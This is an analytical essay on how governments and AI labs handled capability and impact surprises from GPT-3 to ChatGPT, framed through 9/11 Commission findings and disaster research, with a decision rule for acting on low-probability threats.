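# How Governments and Frontier AI Labs Have Handled AI Surprises, from GPT-3 to 2026

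## How organizations come to dismiss scenarios they had already considered

A failure of imagination is a failure to take seriously, or to act on, a scenario that the available evidence made conceivable. The name is a little misleading, because in the best-documented cases somebody had imagined the event and described it in writing to colleagues, who thought it too improbable to deserve money or attention. The phrase became common after the American inquiry into the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since borrowed it. Between 2020, when the language model GPT-3 appeared, and the American export order and training pauses of summer 2026, governments and frontier labs repeatedly had to respond to developments that few of their leaders had planned for. Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train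 the most capable general-purpose models.

Critics called some of those responses underreactions and others overreactions. A response is an underreaction if its cost or force is too small for the risk, and an overreaction if either is too large. The standard for both is what people could know at the time, which is hard to apply because whoever judges the response already knows what happened next. Researchers who study older disasters have worked on this problem for decades, and most of the useful concepts come from them.

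### The hijacking scenario before September 2001

*Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), the eleventh chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report, describes how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), then responsible for airline security rules in the United States, considered a suicide hijacking two years before the September 11 attacks. In August 1999, the FAA's security intelligence office assessed the threat of a hijacking by al Qaeda and listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among a few principal scenarios. The analysts judged it unlikely. They reasoned that al Qaeda wanted to bargain for the release of Omar Abdel Rahman and other prisoners, and that a suicide attack would be "an option of last resort" because it offers no chance to bargain. Their conclusion depended on al Qaeda wanting to bargain, but nobody tested that premise, and the CIA wrote no analysis of hijacking scenarios.

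In early 2001, FAA officials gave a presentation on threats to airlines and airports. They discounted suicide hijacking, according to the security news site OODA Loop (2004), because there was "no indication that any group is currently thinking in that direction." An FAA warning that July dealt with explosives hidden in luggage. Yet officials had considered suicide hijacking closely enough to tell airports in spring 2001 that a hijacker who meant to die in a spectacular explosion would probably prefer a domestic flight, according to press reports reposted by the blog This Modern World.

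Other people in government had considered attacks using aircraft too. In 1998 Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists seized a Learjet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it toward Washington. Pentagon officials said they could scramble fighters but would need rules of engagement from the president. No mechanism existed for getting them, and the exercise ended without a solution. Planners at NORAD, the North American air defense command, considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas hit the Pentagon, but dropped the idea as unrealistic and a distraction from their main subject, a war in Korea. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the possibility was "imaginable, and imagined."

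Imagination was only one of four kinds of failure that the commissioners identified. The other three were policy, capabilities and management.

Policy failed because the available measures seemed out of proportion to the danger. Before September 2001 al Qaeda had killed fewer than 50 Americans. Officials under both Bill Clinton and George W. Bush regarded invading Afghanistan, al Qaeda's sanctuary, as practically inconceivable and never formally deliberated on it. A week before the attacks, Richard Clarke wrote that one school of thought implicitly treated al Qaeda as a nuisance that killed about 20 Americans every 18 to 24 months. On that view, existing policy might well have been proportionate. Even Clarke, in a note urging the national security adviser to picture the day after an attack, wrote of hundreds of dead rather than thousands.

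The commissioners used "capabilities" to mean tools left over from the Cold War. Air defenses faced outward, for example, and the military drew up as many as 13 strike options, none of which their chief author recommended. The commissioners' main example of bad management was the case of two future hijackers. The CIA followed them to Malaysia in January 2000 but lost them in Bangkok. No one alerted the FBI or the immigration service, and the two men landed in Los Angeles on January 15.

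In the decades after Pearl Harbor, American analysts developed a method for avoiding this sort of surprise. They learned to think through how an enemy might attack, identify telltale indicators of the most dangerous possibilities, collect intelligence on those indicators, and build defenses or at least an earlier warning. Nobody applied the method to aircraft as weapons. The 9/11 Commission wrote that the methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried." It argued that if the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had tried them, its analysts would soon have spotted the plotters' main constraint, finding a suicide operative able to fly a large jet. Flight training would then have become something to watch for. In July 2001 an FBI report described possible terrorist interest in flight training in Arizona, and in August Zacarias Moussaoui, a suspicious student at a Minnesota flight school,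 was arrested. Top CIA officials received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly," but it had no effect on warning.

### How a known scenario loses its force

The commissioners knew which indicator to look for because they knew how the attack had gone. They took their caution about hindsight from Roberta Wohlstetter, who in her study of Pearl Harbor distinguished signals (evidence that points to the coming event) from noise (the mass of evidence that points elsewhere or nowhere). In late 1941 American officials had excellent intelligence that Japan was about to attack, but they thought Southeast Asia was the most likely target. Some intercepts suggested Japanese interest in Hawaii, but Wohlstetter wrote that before the event a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings."

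The summer of 2001 was noisy in this way. *The System Was Blinking Red*, the 9/11 Commission's chapter on those months, reports that the president's daily briefs contained more than 40 articles related to Bin Ladin (the Commission's spelling) between January 20 and September 10. On May 24 alone, officials were handling alleged plots in Yemen and Italy and an anonymous tip about a cell in Canada. The specific threats in the president's briefings that spring were all overseas. Officials feared an attack on the Fourth of July, but none came. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, questioned whether the reporting was real, and some wondered whether al Qaeda was feeding the Americans false alarms to study their reactions. The August 6 brief, on Bin Ladin's determination to strike in the United States, was the 36th item that year on him or his network and the first devoted to an attack at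 home. Richard Clarke later testified that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one more speculative theory among tens or hundreds of thousands of threat reports.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was once you know it happened. Baruch Fischhoff measured it in 1975. His participants read about an obscure nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and different groups were told different endings, some of them false. Each group tended to rate the ending it was told as more probable, given the facts, than people who were told no ending did. The effect persisted even when participants were asked to answer as if they did not know the outcome. The bias also applies to false alarms. When a feared event doesn't happen, people tend to think it was never going to.

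Noise explains why one warning gets lost, but not why people overlook a visible danger for years. Barry Turner examined public inquiries into three disasters to explain this in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976). One was at Aberfan, a Welsh mining village where a heap of colliery waste slid down a mountainside in 1966 and buried the school, killing 144 people, 116 of them children. Everyone involved knew that mining was dangerous, but they believed the danger was underground and the waste tips were safe. Turner called the years in which evidence against such beliefs builds up unnoticed the incubation period, and the result a failure of foresight. The common causes he identified include rigid institutional beliefs, neglect of complaints from outsiders, a tendency to minimize emerging danger, and decoys, which are real problems that draw attention away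 from a larger one. Bombs in luggage look like a decoy in this sense. They had brought down airliners, and the FAA and a 1996 presidential commission on aviation security both concentrated on them.

In passages reproduced in the retrospective *Barry Turner*, Turner also wrote that powerful groups specify the hazards they recognize and choose the precautions, while people who see the situation differently may have to confront an official definition. The same retrospective includes a warning from the sociologist Charles Perrow that accident inquiries examine only systems that failed and leave out systems with the same features that did not. Ignored warnings turn up in every post-mortem, but nobody knows how many similar warnings were ignored without an accident following.

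Sometimes people do notice the contrary evidence, examine it carefully, and get used to it. Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986 with seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded some of them, which the design did not allow for. Each time, the shuttle returned safely, and engineers and managers found technical grounds for treating the damage as an acceptable risk. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters argued against flying in such cold weather, but managers overruled them. Vaughan found that people had followed the procedures while gradually loosening their standard for acceptable risk after each safe return.

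A written plan can have a similar effect. Sociologist Lee Clarke's *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (1989) examined the contingency plan for Prince William Sound in Alaska, where the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989 and spilled about 260,000 barrels of oil. Two years before the accident, Alyeska, the oil companies' pipeline consortium, had written up a 200,000-barrel spill because state regulators insisted. Alyeska gave the scenario two pages and called such a spill "highly unlikely." The planners assumed five-knot winds, seas under five feet, flawless communication and perfect coordination between agencies. They estimated that half the oil would be recovered from the sea.

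On the night of the spill, the emergency barge had been unloaded, and reloading its 7,000 feet of floating barrier delayed it by ten hours. Responders had 4,000 gallons of chemical dispersant on hand and needed nearly 500,000. By the third day, winds of 70 miles an hour had stopped the work. Alaska's regulators had approved the plan, so greed on Alyeska's part cannot be the whole explanation. Lee Clarke blamed a "disqualification heuristic," a shared habit of filtering out bad news while giving weight to good news, such as 12 years without a major accident. Such a record is weak evidence of safety, because even if the chance of a disaster were 5% a year, a run that long would occur more than half the time. A Coast Guard vice-admiral who heard of the grounding replied, "That's impossible," and added that "we have the perfect system." Clarke argued that contingency plans serve as symbols that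 organizations control what may be uncontrollable, and he later called them fantasy documents.

The words people use for a danger also suggest how to respond to it. The organizational theorist Karl Weick summed this up as "believing is seeing." *Karl Weick Embracing Curiosity in the Face of Uncertainty*, a tribute from the Academy of Management, presents the idea that people notice what their categories, commitments and capacities have prepared them to notice, and that leaders with no way to respond to a weak signal may not really see it. *Understanding contexts*, a medical article, describes clinicians who labeled infections from central venous catheters a social problem as well as a biological one. The new label helped shape an intervention that lowered the infection rate. Similarly, the label "hijacking" brought to mind hostages, demands and negotiation, and the FAA analysts who called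 suicide a last resort were relying on those associations. Weick observed that even Richard Clarke, in his Learjet scenario, had pictured an aircraft carrying explosives rather than the aircraft itself being used as the explosive.

### Zegart's objection: the agencies knew and did not adapt

All these accounts explain the failures by what people believed or noticed. Choo's *Organizational Disasters* (2008) lists structural impediments alongside blind spots and the denial of risk, and *Spying Blind* (2007), by the political scientist Amy Zegart, puts structure and related organizational problems first. American intelligence officials warned repeatedly during the 1990s of a grave and growing terrorist threat. The FBI made terrorism its top priority in 1998, yet only 6% of its personnel worked on it on September 11, 2001. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, declared war on Bin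 Ladin in a memo of December 1998, but in September 2001 the Counterterrorist Center had only five analysts assigned to him. Zegart counted 340 recommendations for the intelligence agencies in a dozen unclassified studies between 1991 and 2001, of which 35 were successfully implemented and 268 led to no action. She attributes these problems to cultures that resisted new tasks, promotion rules that rewarded the wrong work, and a fragmented structure that no one had the power to direct, and she explicitly denies that they were failures of foresight.

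Much of the 9/11 Commission's own evidence supports her. Tenet's memo reached only a handful of people. The head of the National Security Agency thought it applied to the CIA alone, and CIA officials thought it was meant for the other intelligence agencies.

But the commissioners also describe an episode that doesn't fit her theory well. In the last weeks of December 1999, after Jordan arrested 16 al Qaeda members and a customs agent caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border, the same agencies, with the same cultures and promotion rules, shared information freely and worked together. The arrests were on every evening news program, and the public was already nervous about computer failures at the millennium. Then the alert ended and the government relaxed. Vivid belief in the threat was evidently enough to overcome the agencies' structure for a few weeks, but not to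 retrain their workforce or rewrite their budgets.

The two explanations also address somewhat different questions. Zegart shows that officials recognized al Qaeda as a threat. The Commission faults them for not grasping how many people it might kill, how soon, or by what means. An official can sincerely believe in the general threat and still fund the agency as though the particular attack will never come. The distinction matters for AI because the leaders of frontier labs have talked about catastrophic risk for years, and their statements alone don't show whether their organizations had prepared for any specific form of it.

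### Capability surprise and impact surprise

AI systems can surprise their developers and governments in two ways. A capability surprise occurs when a system can do something that informed people did not expect by that date. An impact surprise occurs when a system with known abilities affects users, markets or politics in ways that its makers or governments did not expect. ChatGPT was mostly an impact surprise, since software developers could already pay to use closely related models when it came out in November 2022.

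The difference between capability surprise and impact surprise affects which criticisms are fair. Forecasts and tests before release can reduce capability surprise, but they reveal much less about impact, which depends on price, ease of use, and what millions of people decide to do with the model. A lab may therefore measure its model correctly and still misjudge the effects of its launch, and a ministry surprised by a market panic may have understood the technology well. The September 11 attacks were closer to an impact surprise, in a loose sense, because people already knew what a fuel-laden airliner was and how fast it flew.

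### When a small probability justifies action

Officials need not act on every scenario somebody has written down. In congressional testimony that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published as *The 9/11 Commission Report*, a Brookings scholar welcomed the call for more imagination but added that security also depends on good judgment and a proper allocation of resources, and that the future is inherently difficult to predict. Resources spent on one imagined attack can't be used for another, so officials need a way to say how probable a threat must be before acting on it makes sense.

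Suppose an official can either act on a threat or leave it alone. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real. Let *C* be the cost of acting needlessly, when it is not. Let *L* be the net loss averted by acting when it is real, that is, the damage prevented minus the cost of the action. Compared with doing nothing, acting gains *L* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected gain is

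*pL* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

This is positive when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*C* + *L*) > *C*, and therefore the rule is to act when

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

With *C* = 1 and *L* = 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. An official who thinks the threat has a 5% chance of being real should therefore act, even though doing so will very probably look foolish afterwards. Across a hundred unrelated threats of this kind, acting every time loses about 95 units on the roughly 95 that come to nothing and averts a net loss of about 250 on the five or so that are real, for a net gain of about 155. A journalist who reviewed the cases one at a time would find about 19 apparent overreactions for every success. At any probability between about 2% and 50%, acting is right even though most of the actions will turn out to have been unnecessary.

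So a false alarm (acting on a threat that does not prove real) is not necessarily an overreaction, and a miss (failing to act on one that does) is not necessarily an underreaction. At a probability of 1%, the official in the example was right to do nothing, even if the threat then proves real and the official has to explain the decision to an inquiry.

*L* is easy to misjudge because it measures the loss that a particular response would avert, which may be far smaller than the loss threatened. Richard Clarke admitted that his policy advice would not have prevented the September 11 attacks even if the new administration had adopted it at once, so its *L* for that purpose was close to zero. When *L* is a million times *C*, a one-in-a-million chance is enough to justify acting, and almost any precaution passes unless someone also counts the harm it might do. Officials also often have options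 between a full response and none, such as starting with an inexpensive measure, or waiting for better evidence if they could still respond later. The harm from false alarms accumulates, since people who have been through several take the next alert less seriously.

### Four questions for each episode

Hindsight distorts several parts of how we judge a response, so it helps to ask separately, for each episode, whether the scenario was on record before the event, who had considered it, what probability they gave it, and what response was proportionate at the time.

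The FAA paper of August 1999 clearly shows that suicide hijacking had been considered in advance. A scenario that appears only in later memoirs deserves much less weight. Those who had considered suicide hijacking included FAA analysts, Richard Clarke, and a Justice Department trial attorney who, apparently on his own initiative, had studied the law on shooting down a hijacked aircraft. None of them had the authority to order a change in airline security. An organization fails differently when a prediction stays in a junior analyst's files than when a minister or chief executive reads and rejects it.

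The record has the least detail on probability. The analysts wrote "unlikely," which could equally mean 1% or 20%, and with a threshold near 2%, those two readings call for opposite decisions. Most officials and executives describe probabilities in words like this without giving numbers, so anyone judging their decisions later has to work with a range.

Whether a response is proportionate then depends on the measure. Rearranging the rule gives the most that a needless response may cost, *L* × *p*/(1 − *p*), which is about 2.6 for *L* = 50 and a probability of 5%. The 9/11 Commission listed stronger cockpit doors and new instructions for air crews among the changes that a serious review could have suggested. Both would plausibly have stayed under such a limit in 1999, even if "unlikely" meant a few percent. An invasion of Afghanistan is much harder to defend on the evidence of that year, and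 the commissioners thought that even a costly change in air defenses would have been "a tough sell" before any such attack had happened.

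## General AI as a fringe idea, and the quiet reception of GPT-3, 2015 to 2022

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual work. Official bodies in Washington and London put their views of it in writing years before ChatGPT, and most thought it was too distant to matter for policy. The British government said it took the risk seriously and promised to look into it, but its first progress report gave no sign that it had.

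### The White House report of 2016

The Obama administration held five public workshops on AI in 2016 and received 161 written submissions. That October it published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The report distinguished "Narrow AI," which does particular jobs such as translation or image recognition, from "General AI," which the council expected would "not be achieved for at least decades." The council wrote that long-term concerns about superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy." In a covering letter, the president's science adviser and the chief technology officer called human-level general intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years.

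The officials had reasons to doubt predictions about general AI. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. One review found that technology forecasts made more than ten years ahead were rarely more accurate than coin flips. The officials also argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same near-term policies whether or not fears about general AI were justified. They said it should work on existing security, privacy and safety problems, and fund some research on the longer term.

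The same report cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded thought there was at least a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. That is hard to reconcile with calling it "very unlikely" by 2036, unless almost all the probability falls between 2036 and 2040. The officials noted that the survey's predictions were highly uncertain, and sided with what they called the consensus of private-sector experts.

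The officials did try seriously to work out what an approaching AGI would look like. Researchers at the workshops suggested three kinds of milestone. One was a single system that could handle broader and less structured tasks, such as all of a household's cleaning. Another was a single method that replaced several specialized ones. The third was progress on a specific technical challenge. Researchers most often cited transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to others. For example, a model trained to translate English into Spanish might use that knowledge to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. The officials recommended that a federal subcommittee track such milestones and report on them regularly to senior leaders, and that companies tell the government when a milestone was likely to be reached soon. American analysts developed a similar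 warning method after Pearl Harbor, in which people were assigned to watch a list of indicators.

President Obama expressed a similar view in an interview with Wired magazine. He told his national security team to worry more about near-term dangers, but he saw some prudence in benchmarks for general intelligence, so that later generations "are going to be able to see it coming and figure it out." The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that had worried about superintelligence for years, quoted his remarks in its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) and called the government's report "very promising."

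The Obama administration left office three months later. Donald Trump's first executive order on AI, in February 2019, covered research funding, data, technical standards and worker training. As far as the public record shows, nobody in the White House checked GPT-3 against the 2016 milestones when it appeared in 2020.

### "Overpopulation on Mars"

Academic opinion was similar. A panel of prominent researchers convened through Stanford University wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), the first report of the *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)*. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind." It recommended that governments acquire technical expertise in AI and that more money go to research on fairness, security, privacy and social effects. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley,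 agreed that the threat was not imminent but questioned whether the panel was too optimistic, according to a press article reposted by the web company gotcha!. The physicist Max Tegmark thought the panel had too hastily dismissed risks from unforeseen technological shifts.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the sceptics their best-known line: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quoted him saying it at a conference in San Francisco. In a written version, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he added, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" In a February 2015 interview, published as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he had said he saw no "realistic path" to such a danger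 from the technology people were working on. He told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that sentient AI might take hundreds or thousands of years, and that talk of evil robots was hiding the more serious problem of lost jobs.

Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars contains an argument about policy, though he was not a policymaker and no policy followed from it. Overpopulation there would develop slowly and visibly, long after the first landing, leaving plenty of time to prepare. Someone who expects a similarly long gap between the first general AI systems and the dangerous ones can reasonably wait. Russell rejected that assumption in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he compared AI research to a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

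In 2011, Shane Legg, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind the year before, estimated a 50% chance that human-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2028. He told TIME in 2023 that he used to bring up artificial general intelligence (AGI) with job applicants to see how they reacted, because many people found the subject "completely bonkers." He said that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, thought his forecast "pretty crazy" until 2023. The host of Google DeepMind's podcast recalled a time when AGI was considered, in Legg's words, "the lunatic fringe."

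Those recollections come from a man whose forecast had become respectable by the time he gave them. The submissions to the White House are better evidence because they date from the period itself. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, told the government that most researchers were skeptical about superintelligence and warned against curtailing research "because of false perceptions of threat." A special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery complained about "celebrity non-experts." The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that "fanciful doomsday scenarios belong in science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs."

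Yet the AAAI also wanted a new discipline of AI safety engineering, and suggested that the government consider limits on how fast automated systems could make decisions in some settings. A researcher at OpenAI, then less than a year old, asked for public money so that the field could work on aligning AI with its users' values early "rather than trying to react to serious problems after they occur." In 2016 people could discuss the control of AI quite freely, but they lost credibility if they raised the idea of a general or superintelligent system.

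### What GPT-3 showed

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a May 2020 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, by Tom Brown and colleagues. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This was more than a hundred times as many as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2. OpenAI had held back the full version of GPT-2 for most of 2019.

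Before GPT-3, developers usually adapted a language model to a particular task by training it further on thousands of examples, which produced a specialized copy. With GPT-3, the user put a few examples in the prompt instead. Given three English words with their French equivalents and then a fourth English word, the model would typically supply the French for the fourth. Its parameters did not change, and the same network could go on to answer trivia questions, correct grammar or do arithmetic. This was at least a partial case of the transfer learning that researchers had told the White House to watch for, and of one method replacing several.

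The other important result was that the improvement had been roughly predictable. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models of different sizes and found that prediction error fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, data or computing power. For parameters, when neither data nor computing power was the bottleneck, the relation was approximately

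*E* = *k* × *N*^(−0.076),

where *E* is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, *N* is the number of parameters and *k* is a constant. Ten times as many parameters therefore multiply the error by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, a reduction of 16%. Going from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters to 175 billion should reduce it by about 30%. A similar curve for computing power had held over many orders of magnitude, and Brown and colleagues found that it continued for about two more with only small deviations.

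GPT-3's error was close to what the scaling law predicted, but the law did not show what a 30% reduction in error would let a model do. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time. The full model almost never missed a two-digit addition and got about 80% of three-digit additions right. The researchers searched the training data for a sample of the three-digit problems and found fewer than 1% of them, so the model had not simply memorized the answers. OpenAI could forecast the error before paying for the training run, but it had to build the model to discover its arithmetic ability, which made GPT-3 a capability surprise.

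GPT-3 also had plain weaknesses. It got fewer than one in ten five-digit additions right, and it did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its longer texts repeated and contradicted themselves. Brown and colleagues wrote that the approach might eventually run into limits, or might already be doing so.

### Who took notice

The people who reacted most strongly were those who looked at how models improved with size. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that neural networks were becoming more general simply by getting larger, and that most of the field was failing to react. Microsoft bought an exclusive license to GPT-3 in September 2020. By the middle of 2021, groups in China and South Korea had announced models of comparable or greater size. That August, more than a hundred researchers at Stanford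 published a long report on such systems, which they named foundation models.

Others focused on GPT-3's mistakes. In *MIT Technology Review* in August 2020, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis described a prompt in which someone adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. In GPT-3's continuation, the drinker was dead. Marcus and Davis concluded that the model had no idea what it was talking about. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, compared scaling up language models to building better airplanes to reach the moon. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in July 2020 that "the GPT-3 hype is way too much," though he called the model a very early glimpse of something that would change the world.

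The critics described the 2020 model accurately, but later models were what mattered for policy. A list of GPT-3's errors was weak evidence about those models because the error rate was falling predictably. It was still reasonable to doubt that the trend would continue, or that better text prediction would ever amount to general intelligence. In 2021, forecasters who made numerical predictions of benchmark progress also guessed too low.

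Governments scarcely reacted to GPT-3. The nearest thing to an official American response came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 15 commissioners whom Congress had asked in 2018 to study what AI meant for defense and competitiveness. In "Artificial Intelligence in Context," a chapter of their 2021 report, they wrote that five years earlier "few would have predicted the recent breakthroughs" in systems that write almost like people, and cited the GPT-3 paper in a footnote. But they also wrote that AI to date had shown "narrow and deep competencies," and another footnote on the same page describes current systems as trained for narrow tasks and unable to generalize to related ones. GPT-3 was the main evidence against that description, but the commissioners cited it only as an example of rapid progress.

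The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence did get results on other subjects. The preface to its *Final Report* noted that Congress had already put a number of the commission's earlier recommendations into the defense authorization act for 2021. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Officials justified the restrictions, which were expensive for American suppliers, by citing military rivalry. Before ChatGPT, American institutions could act forcefully on AI when the danger was of a kind they already recognized.

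### The British promise

Britain came closest to taking AGI seriously. The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (September 2021) said that AGI "may seem like a science fiction concept," but that concern about AI safety was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field." It mentioned the "AI winters," periods when inflated promises collapsed, and the joke that success was always about 20 years away. Even so, it said the government "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, meaning AGI that pursues goals people do not share.

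They also committed the government to setting up "medium and long term horizon scanning functions" within six months to increase its awareness of AI safety. The Office for AI, a small policy unit, would coordinate work across departments to assess long-term risks and whether the government had enough technical expertise. Over a longer period, officials would work with the security services and leading researchers to prevent catastrophes.

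The first progress report, the UK Government's *National AI Strategy - AI Action Plan* (2022), came out ten months later. It lists dozens of achievements by departments, including new scholarships, a defense AI center and an updated map of where crops grow in England. It has no entry on AGI, long-term risk or horizon scanning. The government may have done some of this work privately, especially in the security services, but a unit that had met a six-month deadline would normally appear in a document written to advertise progress.

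A policy paper on regulation came out at the same time. According to Digital Watch's *UK government issues AI action plan and outlines AI regulatory approaches*, the government wanted the principles to have no statutory force at first and emphasized guidance and voluntary measures. An Effective Altruism Forum post about the *UK AI policy report* cited the requirement that regulators' precautions match "actual risk" and interpreted this as a sign that officials were thinking mainly about present dangers.

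### A European law without a place for GPT-3

The European Commission proposed the first comprehensive law on AI, the Artificial Intelligence Act, in April 2021, almost a year after the GPT-3 paper. Its drafters sorted AI systems by "intended purpose," the use the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documents and advertising. They proposed banning a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring by public authorities. They classed others as high-risk, including AI built into regulated products and listed uses in eight areas such as education, employment and policing. Providers of high-risk systems would have to check their training data, keep technical documentation and show that the system was accurate and secure. A few other systems, such as chatbots, would only have to be disclosed as AI, and the rest would face no new obligations.

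GPT-3 clearly counted as an AI system under the draft, whose definition covered software that generates content. But OpenAI sold access to it for almost any purpose, and the draft's list of high-risk uses did not include general-purpose use. Suppose a small company used GPT-3 to build a tool for screening job applications. Because recruitment was a high-risk use, the company would be the provider of a high-risk system and would have to vouch for the quality of training data it had never seen and could not obtain. OpenAI, which had chosen the data and trained the model, would have no obligations under the high-risk rules. If another customer used GPT-3 to write thousands of misleading news articles, the draft's disclosure rule for deepfakes would not apply, because it covered images, audio and video but not text.

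The drafters had provided for new developments by allowing the Commission to add high-risk uses later without a new law, as long as they fell within the same eight areas. Because it could add only uses, the Commission could have added a new kind of hiring software but not a model for being unusually capable.

There was a good case for sorting AI systems by use. European product safety law has long worked that way, and the harm a system does depends heavily on where it is deployed. A model that sorts asylum applications needs more scrutiny than one that writes poems. The Commission had also set out its approach in a white paper in February 2020, three months before GPT-3 appeared. The drafters were working with categories from a period when each system did one task, and they do not seem to have considered and rejected general-purpose models.

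The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, raised the gap in comments on the draft in August 2021. In November the Slovenian government, which then chaired the negotiations among member states, proposed an article on general-purpose systems, but it mainly confirmed that their makers had no duties unless they intended a high-risk use. The French government, which chaired next, proposed in the spring of 2022 that the makers meet some of the high-risk requirements. Member states agreed on a version of this on December 6, 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, and left the details to later rules.

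### How good was the sceptics' case?

In 2016 the case for doubting general AI was strong. The transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, was a year away, and nobody had published scaling laws for it. Even people who were trying to build AGI had doubts about the available methods. An article from December 2018, excerpted in Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality*, reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, did not think deep neural networks alone would produce AGI. The field also had a history of inflated promises, and researchers had reason to fear that the next disappointment would cost them their funding.

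But the White House officials also noted that the speed of recent progress had surprised experts. On a well-known image recognition test, the best system's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, below the human rate of about 5%. And if forecasts more than ten years out are little better than coin flips, so is the forecast of "at least decades." The poor record of prediction was a reason to be less sure about timing in both directions, but the officials treated it mainly as a reason to expect a long wait.

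Their claim that the right policies were the same either way holds for many inexpensive measures, such as research on security, but not for anything that takes years to build. A government that wants the ability to test advanced models, or legal powers over the companies that train them, has to start developing these well before it needs to use them.

It is harder to establish whether stigma made things worse, since someone who thinks AGI is centuries away and someone who is embarrassed to mention it will both leave it out of a report. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, suspected that the officials knowingly understated the technology's importance to avoid alarming the public. The slow shift in opinion after 2020 is better evidence. By Legg's account, Hinton and Bengio changed their minds only in 2023, three years after GPT-3 and the scaling laws.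 Reasonable doubt about text prediction explains some of that delay, but some of it probably reflects the professional consequences of being early in a field whose main society had told the government that the threat was a false perception.

Stigma cannot explain the British case, because ministers included AGI in a published strategy without obvious political damage and then had nothing to report. This looks more like the problem Amy Zegart found in the American intelligence agencies, which recognized a threat but failed to adapt to it.

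A list of milestones and a committee to watch them was a roughly proportionate response to the evidence available in 2016, and the mistake was not keeping it up. By 2021 there was a measured trend, a working model, and several companies with the money to follow the trend further. This justified a small team of engineers to test each new model and report to someone with authority to act, but not a halt to research or licensing for every laboratory. If such a team cost a thousandth of the loss it could avert, it would be worth having as long as the probability of that loss was above about 0.1%, and few sceptics had claimed to be certain that the probability was lower.

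## How developers misjudged their own releases, from GPT-2 to GPT-4o

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, with a blog post and a tweet from Sam Altman. It was free, anyone could sign up, and the staff called it a "low-key research preview." More than a million people used it within five days. Although OpenAI had built the model and tried it out on testers, hardly anyone there expected even a tenth as many users. Other developers have also misjudged their releases, some by expecting harm that did not come.

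### The launch of ChatGPT

ChatGPT began as a way to improve OpenAI's language models, according to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023). GPT-3 often failed to produce what its users wanted. One remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's responses and further training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. Conversation suited this method because it supplies constant feedback. But early testers were lukewarm, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kahn that they didn't know what to talk to the chatbot about. OpenAI switched to building expert chatbots for particular professions, found that it lacked the right data, and returned to the general chatbot almost as a last resort.

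Forbes gave a similar account in February 2023, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. According to Forbes, OpenAI shelved the chatbot in the fall of 2022 and reversed the decision in November, after the specialized versions had failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had excited the public. "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman said.

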